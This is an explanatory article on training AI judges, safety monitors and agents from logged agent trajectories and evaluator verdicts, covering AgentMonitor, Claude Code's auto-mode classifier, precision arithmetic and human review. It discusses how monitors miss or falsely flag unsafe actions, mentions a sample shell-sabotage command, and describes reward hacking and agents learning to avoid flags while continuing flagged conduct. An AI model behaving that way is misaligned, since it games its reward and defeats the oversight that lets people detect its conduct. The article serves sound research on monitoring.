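# Training AI evaluators and agents on logged agent work and monitor judgments

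## What an agent log contains and how it becomes training data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a file system. While it works, the surrounding software usually keeps a log of the instructions the agent received, the text it wrote, the tools it called and the results. In many systems, another model scores the agent's work, and the score is added to the log. Developers keep logs mainly for debugging and security review. But because a log records what the agent did in a particular situation, and often how that was scored, it is already close to the form of training data. Developers can therefore use it to train either the agent or the model that scores it.

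A trajectory is the ordered steps of one attempt at one task. An evaluator is a model that scores the agent's work. It is called a judge if it grades quality and a monitor if it looks for unsafe or unwanted conduct. The verdict is the score or class the evaluator assigns, separate from the reasons it writes down.

Verdicts of this kind have become routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that on several subscription plans the company's coding agent now sends tool calls through a classifier by default instead of interrupting the user for approval. An afternoon of programming can therefore produce many machine judgments that no person has looked at. Whether they should be used for training depends on what else the log contains and how often the judgments are wrong.

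### One record from 2023

AutoGPT was an early open-source program that let OpenAI's GPT models pursue a task step by step with little supervision. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes AgentMonitor, a monitor for AutoGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. The models are long obsolete, but the paper includes its prompts and some sample records in full, so it is easy to follow a record from start to finish.

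At each step, AutoGPT wrote some "thoughts" (reasoning, a plan and a self-criticism) and one command, such as writing a file or running Python code. A simple program first checked whether the command accessed the internet or the file system. If it did neither, the command went through without a verdict. Otherwise, the monitor received the task, a short description of the task, the agent's previous response, the prompt behind the current action, the contents of any file about to run, and the action itself. The monitor wrote out its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant safe and on-task. It halted the run if the score was below 68.

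In one sample record, dated 13 August 2023, the task was to create a text file for each of five strings, including "Hello World" and "Yum". The agent proposed a short Python loop. The monitor wrote that the action was safe and fitted the task, and scored it 84.3. Next to this record, the paper includes a hand-written output for the same task, which contained a command that would have sabotaged the user's shell configuration and scored 10.2.

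The threshold of 68 came from a search over every possible cut-off on part of the data. It falls within the range of 50 to 75 that the prompt told the monitor to use for uncertain cases, so two equally uncertain actions could score 67 and 69 and receive opposite verdicts. One worked example in the prompt gives a score of 72.6 to an action whose safety it describes as not fully clear, and that action passes because its score is above 68.

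### What a log should keep

For anyone who wants to reuse such records later, eight fields matter most.

| Field | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Prompt: task, standing instructions, earlier messages | Rebuilding the situation in which the agent acted |
| Agent's model version | Separating the current agent's conduct from that of its predecessors |
| Tool calls and their results | Checking what happened against what the agent wrote about it |
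| Evaluator's version and prompt | Grouping verdicts that share one standard, and discarding a batch after a bug |
| Evaluator's reasons | Finding correct verdicts that rest on wrong grounds |
| Verdict, as a raw score | Moving the threshold, or ranking cases for review |
| Human correction | Measuring the evaluator's errors, and training it on better labels |
| Final outcome | Testing every other field against something that no model judged |

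OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the field list of an open standard for software logging, covers much of what an agent log contains. It has separate fields for the model a developer requested and the model that answered, because the two names can differ. In its example values, the request is for "gpt-4" and the reply comes from "gpt-4-0613". It also has fields for an evaluation's metric name, score, label and explanation, but none for the task's outcome or a person's correction of the score, the two fields that would let someone check whether the evaluator was right. It warns that message histories are likely to contain personal data.

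Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does have a correction field. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that when a reviewer changes a score, the software keeps the original value, the reviewer's name and the reason for the change. Developers can also run a new evaluator over an old log. By default, the software adds the new scores beside the old ones, as UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes. Both features work only if someone stored the full record.

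Changing an evaluator's prompt can change its labels even when the model and the outputs it judges stay the same. When Naihin and colleagues removed the four worked examples from AgentMonitor's prompt, the share of its flags that were right rose from 82.1% to 90.9%, and the share of bad outputs it caught fell from 98.3% to 93.4%. One worked example in the prompt also contains an error. Its reasoning assigns the action to the "unsure" category, whose scores should run from 50 to 75, but then gives it 44.2. Anyone who finds such an error later will want to know which stored verdicts it affected.

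The evaluator's exact input belongs in the log for the same reason. AgentMonitor read the agent's thoughts and its previous response, and removing the previous response reduced accuracy more than removing any other component Naihin and colleagues tested. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the engineers worried that the agent's own prose could sway it toward a bad decision, and because adding that prose and the tool results made performance worse on their test set. Verdicts from the two systems therefore rest on different evidence, even when the action is identical.

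A log should also have a separate field for the judge's reasons. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed 1,131 errors that judge models had flagged in agents' work. In 289 cases, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly. If a log keeps only the verdict, those cases look the same as those with sound explanations.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive for a bank, and that the data sits with several companies that do not share it. They advise firms to log selectively. That seems sensible for catching failures, but it creates a problem for training because a trajectory with missing steps no longer contains the situation the agent was responding to.

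### From record to training example

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The record about the five text files could enter fine-tuning in several forms, each of which depends on the verdict differently.

To make a labelled case for the evaluator, a developer uses everything the monitor read as the input and the right answer as the target, here "safe", perhaps with good reasons attached. The source of that answer matters because a reviewer who read the Python loop and agreed adds information from outside the monitor. Using the monitor's own 84.3 as the target would instead be self-training, in which a model learns from labels or outputs it produced itself.

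Filtered fine-tuning trains the agent, and uses only the trajectories that an evaluator or a test accepted. The training raises the probability of what the agent did at each step, given what it had in front of it at the time:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau \in A} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $A$ is the set of accepted trajectories, $a_t$ is the agent's output at step $t$ of trajectory $\tau$, $h_t$ is everything in its context before that step (tool results included), and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The verdict only determines which trajectories are in $A$, so a trajectory that barely passed with a score of 69 counts as much in the sum as one that scored 95.

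AgentMonitor's prompt instructed it to disregard typos, errors and clumsy code if the action was safe and on-task, so a set of trajectories that passed it could be full of programs that do not work. AutoGPT's test suite checked separately for success. For example, one task asked for Tesla's 2022 revenue, and the test checked whether a text file contained the string "81,462". A developer needs success checks to train a competent agent, and safety checks as well if the agent must also be safe.

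A preference pair consists of two answers to the same task, one marked as better, and training moves the model towards the better one. A single log entry contains only one answer, so someone has to find or make a second. The AutoGPT data held 422 attempts at 29 tasks, about 15 per task, which leaves plenty of candidates. For the text-file task, the answers that scored 84.3 and 10.2 already form a pair. Judging a pair is easier for the evaluator than applying a threshold because it only has to get the order right, though that is still hard when the scores are as close as 84.3 and 83.9.

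In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward could be AgentMonitor's score divided by 100, or the result of the task's own test with a penalty for each flag. Naihin and colleagues suggested something like this in an appendix. A test suite records the same failure whether the agent returns nothing or deletes the user's files, but a monitor could penalize the deletion much more heavily. Because RL usually runs on fresh attempts, the old log mostly supplies tasks and starting points, and the evaluator keeps judging new attempts throughout training. Its mistakes therefore have more influence than they would in a fixed dataset. If some kind of bad work reliably scores well, training will make the agent more likely to produce it. This is called reward hacking, which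 means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

### Why a verdict is not a label

The ground truth for a case is its correct label, established by a test, a real outcome or careful human review. An evaluator's verdict is an estimate of that label, and three numbers describe how good its verdicts are. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misbehaviour monitors, reports a "miss rate", which is one minus recall, and calls the false positive rate the "false alarm rate".

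Recall and the false positive rate each look at one kind of case, bad or good. Precision mixes the two, so it also depends on how common bad cases are. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of bad cases,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

AgentMonitor had a precision of 82.1% and a recall of 98.3% on an artificial test set, so these figures may not show how well it would label real logs. Naihin and colleagues started with 1,965 ordinary AutoGPT outputs and checked 100 of them by hand. They found one off-task and none unsafe, so they labelled all 1,965 safe. They then wrote 57 bad outputs (30 unsafe, 27 off-task) and swapped them in at random until bad outputs made up 30% of the data.

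What follows is arithmetic on the published figures and does not appear in the study. Take 1,000 outputs from that test set. About 300 are bad and AgentMonitor flags 295 of them. If those 295 are 82.1% of all flags, there are 359 flags in total, and 64 of them fell on good outputs. There are 700 good outputs, so the false positive rate is 64 in 700, or about 9%. (As a check, this implies an accuracy of 93.1%, which is what the study reports.)

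Now suppose 1% of outputs are bad, or ten out of 1,000. The monitor catches nearly all ten. It also flags about 9% of the 990 good outputs, or 91. Only ten of the 101 flags are correct, a precision of about 10%. About nine in ten "unsafe" labels would be wrong, even though the monitor's behaviour on any given output has not changed.

The 1% figure comes from the hand check of 100 ordinary outputs, which found a single case, too few to estimate a rate reliably. More recent deployments suggest a lower rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from deliberate testing. Alerts are not the same as bad cases, and a trajectory is a larger unit than one output, but these numbers still make a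 1% rate of serious misconduct hard to believe.

Newer monitors are better, and the calculation is kinder to them up to a point. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones; a slower stage, which reasons before it answers, looks again at whatever the filter flagged. Together they flag 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones. The first figure comes from 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The second comes from only 52 real cases, taken from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it is rough. Putting both systems through the formula gives these precisions (again, arithmetic):

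| Share of bad cases | AgentMonitor | Claude Code, fast filter | Claude Code, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 82% | 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 37% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

The fast filter from 2026 performs almost the same as AgentMonitor did in 2023, though Anthropic tuned the filter to over-flag. If a log records "flagged" without recording which stage raised the flag, it mixes mostly wrong labels with mostly right ones. When only one case in a thousand is bad, even the full system's flags are wrong five times out of six.

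Other work also finds that many alarms are false. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculate that a detector with a recall of 63% and a false positive rate of 10% has a precision of 25% when one run in twenty fails, and 6% when one in a hundred does. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that, across mainstream agent safety monitors, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were raised on safe trajectories.

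High precision can also make a poor judge look good. Naagarajan and Streif also used an off-the-shelf language model to judge 660 customer-service runs, where the final state of a database determined whether the agent had succeeded. The model labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 596 of the 660 runs had failed, its precision must have been around 90%, but its confidence scores ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance.

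The damage depends on which labels the training uses. At a 1% rate of bad outputs, AgentMonitor passes about 899 good outputs for every 0.2 bad ones, so its "safe" labels are almost all correct, while its "unsafe" labels are almost all wrong. Filtered fine-tuning uses only the passed outputs, so these errors do it little harm. The harm is greater than the figure suggests, though, because 99% of the outputs were fine before any filtering, and the recall behind the figure was measured on 57 hand-written texts, some of them crude. A developer who trains an evaluator on the flags as examples of unsafe conduct, or who subtracts reward for each flag, would mostly be discouraging acceptable work.

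An agent fine-tuned only on trajectories with no flags would learn mostly from short tasks, because longer trajectories are more likely to contain a false flag. AutoGPT's attempts averaged 4.7 outputs each. If the monitor checked every output and its false flags were independent, 36% of clean attempts would contain at least one, and for a task of twenty steps the figure would be 85%. AgentMonitor stops the run when it flags an output, so the log of a flagged attempt is incomplete.

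### Four views on reuse

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with the logs. Some would have people check the verdicts and then train only the evaluator on the checked ones. Others would let the evaluator learn from its own unchecked judgments, because there are far too many for people to read and because its errors might shrink with practice. A more ambitious proposal is to train the agent on its own logged work, with an evaluator or a test choosing the trajectories or setting the reward; the appendix by Naihin and colleagues leans toward this. Others would keep a monitor's verdicts out of the agent's training altogether, since the agent might learn to avoid flags while continuing the conduct behind them, and the developer could then no longer rely on the monitor to detect it. Some of these positions are compatible: a laboratory can train its evaluator on checked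 verdicts and still keep all verdicts out of the agent's training. Much of the disagreement is about facts, namely whether errors in self-made labels grow, whether penalties remove bad behaviour or only the flags, and whether the stored records are a fair sample of what agents do.

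## The case for training the evaluator on judgments that people have checked

A developer can use agent logs to train only the evaluator, on verdicts that a person has corrected or a test has confirmed. The corrections add outside information about the kind of case the evaluator gets wrong. A failed attempt also does limited damage, because the developer can compare the retrained evaluator with the old one before switching, and the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

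### A precedent in content moderation

Companies trained classifiers this way before there were agents to monitor. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment in text. Much of the difficulty was that harmful examples were rare. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one example.

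Each round of their cycle started with a large random draw of live traffic, which the current classifier scored. Three methods then selected texts from the draw in parallel. One picked texts at random, so that part of the data kept the proportions of real traffic. Another picked from texts that scored above a threshold, which were likely to be bad, and the third picked texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled the selected texts, the engineers retrained the classifier, and the new version scored the next draw.

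To measure what this selection contributed, they trained two series of classifiers, both starting from the same 6,000 public examples and adding about 2,000 labelled texts from live traffic in each of three rounds. About 40% of the texts added using the full selection strategy contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. The full strategy therefore found about twelve times as many bad cases for the same amount of labelling, and the classifier trained on them improved more in every category.

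Markov and colleagues found that adding labelled live traffic to the training data greatly improved their classifiers. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. Training on about 90,000 public texts and 69,000 synthetic ones gave scores of 0.086 for self-harm and 0.551 for hateful content. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised these to 0.621 and 0.843. In a separate trial, they added a large quantity of generated text and labelled it according to the prompts used to generate it, so any text generated from a prompt for harmful content counted as harmful. This made the classifier worse. The result is fairly direct evidence for preferring fewer checked labels to many unchecked ones, although the unchecked labels were for synthetic text, not real traffic.

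OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same cycle for a later moderation model, whose training data came from combining real-world data, expert annotation and active learning, in which the model's own scores help decide what people label next. It is less clear whether the method carries over to agents at a reasonable cost, because a person can label a short message in seconds but may need half an hour for an agent's trajectory.

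### The procedure for agent logs

The selection can follow the same pattern, with some trajectories drawn at random, some that the evaluator flagged and some near its threshold. The random part has to include work that the evaluator passed, or nobody will find out what it missed. (Any such choice also skews the data, a problem for the later discussion of whether stored records are a fair sample.)

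The reviewer then reads the trajectory and corrects both the verdict and the reasons. *Judge the Judge* (Mabrouk, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service, in which the agent successfully cancels a booking without checking whether the airline's rules allow it. The judge needs the reviewer's explanation to learn which rule it lacked, because a label of "non-compliant" shows only that it was wrong to pass the case. Mabrouk, whose company Agenta makes evaluation software, also recommends a yes-or-no verdict over a five-point scale, because people apply the finer distinctions inconsistently, which leaves the judge without a stable target to learn.

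Reviewers usually know more than the evaluator did. In the dataset that Pisupati and colleagues built, the judges saw a trajectory only up to the step they were judging, while the reviewers saw all of it. Hindsight improves labels, but it can also produce some that nobody could have predicted from the evidence available at the time. An evaluator that judges steps as they happen can only learn to guess those labels, so reviewers should mark which corrections depended on later events.

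OpenAI held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on cases where its hired annotators and its own auditors disagreed, and used the sessions to rewrite the labelling instructions. For each category, the auditors checked ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier had scored as more likely undesired than not. Nearly all of the text was harmless, so in a random sample agreement would have looked high even if the annotators often missed undesired text. To catch older mistakes, the engineers split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to score the other half. Where a score contradicted the stored label, they marked the label as suspect. Auditors checked a random sample of the suspect labels, and if more than 30% of the sample was wrong, people relabelled all the suspect cases.

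Before training, the developer sets aside test cases, splitting the logs by task rather than at random. Logs contain many attempts at the same task (about fifteen per task in the AutoGPT data), so with a random split an evaluator could score well by recognising a task whose answer it had learned. Mabrouk split his airline conversations by task, with 480 for improving the judge and 112 for checking it. The test cases should also come from later dates than the training cases, because the evaluator will work on future logs. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with people that occurs when the incoming cases change but the judge doesn't, and a split by date gives some warning of it.

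The training itself is the simplest part. Developers often use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The old and new evaluators then judge the same test cases, which nobody has used for training or for choosing settings. Precision and recall should be reported separately, at a realistic rate of bad cases, for the reasons in the earlier base-rate calculation. It also helps to list the cases that only the old evaluator got right. If the new evaluator corrects twelve of the old one's errors but makes eight new ones, the net gain of four hides the new errors, which may all be of one kind.

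### Two judges trained this way

In *CODA*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on judgments checked by tests instead of human reviewers. They needed a model that could tell whether an attempt had succeeded so that they could train an agent to operate scientific software from screenshots. They collected agents' attempts at web and desktop tasks from two existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge them. They kept only the judgments that matched verified results and fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of about 4,700.

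They tested the judge on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for judges of web agents, and on 377 attempts at tasks from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software. Precision here is the share of attempts the judge called successful that really were. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | AgentRewardBench: precision | AgentRewardBench: recall | ScienceBoard: precision | ScienceBoard: recall |
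|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one run | 64.5 | 83.4 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 73.5 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 80.1 |
| Four runs, all must agree | 76.1 | 79.5 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Four runs across two models | 81.2 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 74.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision by nine points on AgentRewardBench but lowered its recall by more than four. On ScienceBoard, precision rose by about two points and recall didn't change. These results contradict Sun and colleagues' statement that fine-tuning mainly improved recall. After fine-tuning, more than half of the ScienceBoard attempts that the judge called successful were still failures. The agent that produced them solves only about 13% of those tasks, so false successes easily outnumber real ones. Running the judge four times and accepting only unanimous verdicts helped far more on that benchmark than fine-tuning did. CODA therefore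 gives modest support to the case for checked labels, mostly on web tasks, which also supplied part of the training data.

The other example comes from a vendor, so its claims warrant some skepticism. LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, and Fireworks, which hosts and trains open models, built a judge from LangChain's production logs. LangChain's *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (2026) describes the target as "perceived error", meaning that the user thinks the assistant made a mistake, whether or not it did. The judge looks for signs such as the user correcting the assistant or repeating a request.

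Models, not people, produced most of the labels. A panel of models judged each conversation, and if they all agreed, their answer became the label. If they disagreed, a second panel read the first panel's arguments and tried to decide. People labelled only the cases the second panel couldn't settle, and the post doesn't give their number.

The team fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 707 conversations with a documentation assistant. Its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 96.1% on 178 held-out conversations with the same assistant, a gain of ten correct verdicts, and from 83.2% to 90.8% on 184 conversations with a different product that it had never trained on. LangChain says the judge outperforms frontier models, including GPT-5.5. That is true on the second product, by three conversations, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on the first, at 98.9%.

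Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 18% of the second product's conversations contained a perceived error. A judge that always answered "no error" would score about 82%, and the untrained model's 83.2% is hardly better. The post doesn't report precision or recall. The transfer to a second product is still the post's most interesting result, because it suggests that the model learned something about how users complain and didn't just memorise one assistant's topics. The claim that the model is 10 to 100 times cheaper than frontier models seems plausible for its size, but no outside party has confirmed it.

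### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A test can confirm that an evaluator gave the right verdict, but not that it had a good reason. The Counsel dataset gives an idea of how often a correct verdict comes with a bad reason. Pisupati and colleagues had two open-weight agents attempt customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, and one of them also attempted data-analysis tasks. Three judges (Qwen3, and GPT-OSS-120B at low and at high reasoning effort) then examined every step and flagged each error they saw with a written critique. Three professional data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, reviewed the flags in 225 trajectories. They marked each flag as spot on, as correctly placed but badly explained, or as one the judge should not have raised.

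Of the 1,131 flags, 555 were spot on (49%), 289 were in the right place but had a poor explanation (26%), and 287 were wrong altogether (25%). The share that were wrong altogether was 41% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, 16% for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, and 13% for Qwen3. But Qwen3 produced only 148 spot-on flags, against 250 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. The reviewers looked only at trajectories with at least one flag and judged only the flagged steps, so the data don't cover problems that all three judges missed.

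Suppose a developer keeps every flag that pointed at a real error and trains a new evaluator on those, critiques included. That leaves 844 examples, and 289 of them, about a third, have a poor explanation. Fine-tuning on written reasons minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(r, v \mid x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_k \mid x, r_{<k}) - \log p_\theta(v \mid x, r)$$

where $x$ is what the evaluator reads, $r$ is its written reasons, made up of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $v$ is the verdict, here a single token. If the reasons run to 150 tokens, then 150 of the 151 terms reward the model for reproducing them. The last term is where the trouble comes from, because it trains the model to reach its verdict by way of those reasons. Take the airline case again, and imagine that the judge had marked the cancellation non-compliant because the agent didn't apologise. The verdict is correct,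 and a model trained on this record learns to look for apologies. It will then flag a curt agent that did check the rules, and pass a polite one that didn't.

CODA's filter has the same gap. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guessed at random would match the verified result half the time, and every correct guess would enter the training set with whatever justification the judge had written. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) attributes the general problem to training that checks final answers without supervising the reasoning, so a model can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

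Checking that the reasons agree with the verdict doesn't help much, because even bad reasons nearly always support the verdict they come with. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, human annotators found reasoning that contradicted its conclusion in only 1.8% of the cases they read. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a stricter check, which an explanation passes only if it correctly names a specific and substantive difference between two answers. Remarks such as "more complete" don't count.

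A developer could drop the reasons and train on verdicts alone, but that could make the evaluator less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found this effect in judges told to answer without explaining first, though those judges had no training for the task and a fine-tuned one might do better. A middle option is reinforcement learning in which the evaluator writes reasons but training rewards only the verdict. *SpeechCritic* (2026), on judges of recorded speech, found signs that this made the cited evidence more accurate, but it also warns that persuasive explanations can accompany wrong verdicts. With labels like Counsel's, the safest choice is probably to train on the reasons in the 555 spot-on cases and use the other 576 for their verdicts only, with the 287 wrong flags changed to "no error".

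### Correcting the prompt instead of the weights

The same corrections can improve an evaluator without any training. LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Corrections* describes the usual routine, in which experts correct a sample of verdicts and the team adds some of the corrected cases to the judge's prompt as examples, then keeps tracking how often the judge agrees with the experts. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding human-labelled examples to the prompt raised the judge's average agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

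Mabrouk automated the rewriting with a second model, which reads the judge's mistakes alongside the reference explanations and proposes new rules for the prompt. Accuracy on the 112 held-out conversations rose from 61% to 74%. The starting accuracy was weak, since about 62% of the whole collection was compliant and a judge that approved everything would have scored about the same. The code published with the talk lists a smaller gain, from 65.2% to 69.6%. A model also wrote the reference explanations, using the results of automatic checks, so the experiment tested the method more than it tested human correction.

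Prompts can overfit as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a failed attempt to adjust a code-quality judge over six rounds against 54 software repositories that experts had labelled. The judge came to fit the ten cases used for tuning but not the experts' judgment in general. Kleinkop and colleagues warn that a prompt change that fixes known failures can break cases the judge used to get right. In their experiments, repeated prompt correction restored a judge's performance after they had shifted the mix of cases, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. The judge also received a human score for every case, which no real deployment would supply.

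The evidence for changing the weights is also mixed. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026), another vendor's account, reports that fine-tuning on pairs of answers ranked by people raised one judge's accuracy from 57.9% to 62.6% and lowered another's from 62.6% to 61.3%. On 297 test cases, a score near 60% has a standard error of almost three points, so either change could be due to chance. The training was also an indirect way to make a judge, because it taught the models to write the preferred answers rather than to compare answers. In a small pilot with an agent monitor, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found large gains from choosing a better prompt and no significant further gain from fine-tuning.

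Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tried something between the two. They left the model's weights unchanged and placed 32 trainable vectors before the text, which the model processes like words although they don't correspond to any. They trained this "soft prompt" on 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and it beat the standard written instructions in all twelve combinations of model and criterion. The comparison slightly favours the soft prompt, because they tried two ways of initialising the vectors and reported the one that did better on the test set. They also gave the models the full guidelines that the human raters had used. This improved toxicity ratings for every model, in one case by a very large amount, but had mixed effects on the other two criteria.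 So a model can fail to reliably apply a written standard that people can follow, and in those cases a few thousand rated examples taught the model what the guidelines did not.

A developer can read a prompt, undo a change to it in a minute, and start improving it with a few dozen corrections. Fine-tuning makes more sense once there are hundreds or thousands of checked cases and enough traffic that a small trained model costs less than a large one with a long prompt. A developer who fine-tunes should compare the result with the best available prompt, not the original one. Otherwise, the developer may credit fine-tuning with an improvement that better instructions would have produced.

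### The cost and the errors of human review

The obvious objection is that people are too slow to review every log. Counsel's reviewers needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service trajectory and 30 for a data-analysis one, so a single pass through all 225 trajectories took roughly 80 hours, or a little over four minutes per flag. At 20 minutes each, reviewing as many trajectories as CODA had judgments (4,700) would take one person nearly 1,600 hours, which is most of a working year.

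People can help train an evaluator without checking every judgment. LangChain's judge improved with about 700 labelled conversations, and where tasks come with a reliable test, as in CODA, people write the test once and can apply it to any number of attempts. LangChain also reduces human work by calling in people only when models disagree, which is riskier because models can agree and be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied European human-rights cases and found that three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (between 0.16 and 0.33). Having people also check a random sample of the cases where models agree would at least show how often the models are wrong together.

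That study also supports the other half of the objection, that human labels are unreliable. On one criterion, the annotators' agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because nearly all the ratings were among the highest scores, which makes real agreement hard to distinguish from chance. Counsel's reviewers did much better, at 0.78, but that figure comes from only the 15 trajectories that all three labelled. The other 210 had one labeller each.

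How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose verdicts are yes or no, reviewers err at a rate $e$, and their errors are unrelated to the evaluator's. An evaluator with true accuracy $a$ will then agree with the reviewers at a rate of

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, an evaluator whose accuracy improves from 90% to 95% will appear to improve from 82% to 86%, and a perfect one would score 90%. Reviewer errors shrink the measured gain, but the better evaluator still scores higher.

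Errors that the reviewers and the evaluator share are worse. If reviewers consistently approve some kind of bad work, the evaluator learns to do the same, and its measured agreement with them rises. Reviewers may also shift towards the judge's opinion, since they typically read its critique next to the trajectory, as Counsel's reviewers did. Extra human effort is therefore most useful in the test set, where several people can label each case without first seeing the evaluator's verdict. Labelling a few hundred cases this way would take each reviewer a hundred hours or more, but it could expose a bias that thousands of training examples, each checked by one person, would pass on to the evaluator.

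## The case for letting the evaluator learn from its own judgments

The main reason to let an evaluator learn from its own judgments is that a developer who can pay people to label a few hundred test cases usually can't pay them to label tens of thousands of training cases. Human labels also go out of date because, as Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, they describe the answers of older, weaker models and fit each new model less well. The problem is probably worse for agents, since a new agent may have new tools and make mistakes that no reviewer has seen. An evaluator that generates its own training data can use the current agent's work, and the main expense is computing time.

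Relying on human judgment may also limit how good an evaluator can get. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that models which surpass people will need better feedback than people can give. That seems plausible for long trajectories, where a wrong file path at step 12 can spoil the result at step 90. But the paper asserts this limit without measuring it, and a strong model could easily be wrong on the same cases that people find hard.

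A model's verdicts contain no information the model didn't already have, so a useful method has to add some. In 2024, researchers at Meta and two universities published three methods that later work builds on. The models they used are now obsolete, but the procedures still show where the extra information can come from.

### Pairs with a known order

Wang and colleagues start with requests that people typed into a chatbot. For each request, a model writes a normal answer, then a slightly different request and a good answer to that one. For example, if the original asks for a list of names sorted by surname, the altered version might ask for them sorted by length. The second answer is competent but doesn't answer the original request, so the developer knows the first answer should be preferred without anyone labelling the pair.

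The judge reads the original request with both answers in random order, then writes its reasoning and a verdict. It does this fifteen times for each pair. The training set includes one judgment per pair, picked at random from those that chose the right answer, and excludes pairs where none did. After fine-tuning, the new judge evaluates the same pairs again, and the next round of fine-tuning starts from the original weights. A better judge gets more pairs right, so harder cases should enter the training set in later rounds.

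The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the answer pairs came from 20,582 requests that a model had classified as reasoning problems. Each round had fifteen judgments per request, or about 309,000 in total. Mixtral wrote the answers and the first round's judgments, so the judge didn't learn only from its own judgments.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, and agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. For comparison, they trained another judge the same way on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human ratings determine the better answer in each pair. All figures are percentages.

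| Round | RewardBench, constructed pairs | RewardBench, human-rated pairs | MT-Bench agreement with people, constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 78.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 88.3 | not run | 78.9 |

The human ratings did better in the first round, but the constructed pairs were slightly ahead from the third round on. A conventional reward model, which outputs a score without reasoning, reached 88.8 with the same human ratings. So the constructed pairs roughly matched human labels on this benchmark, even though they required no human labelling.

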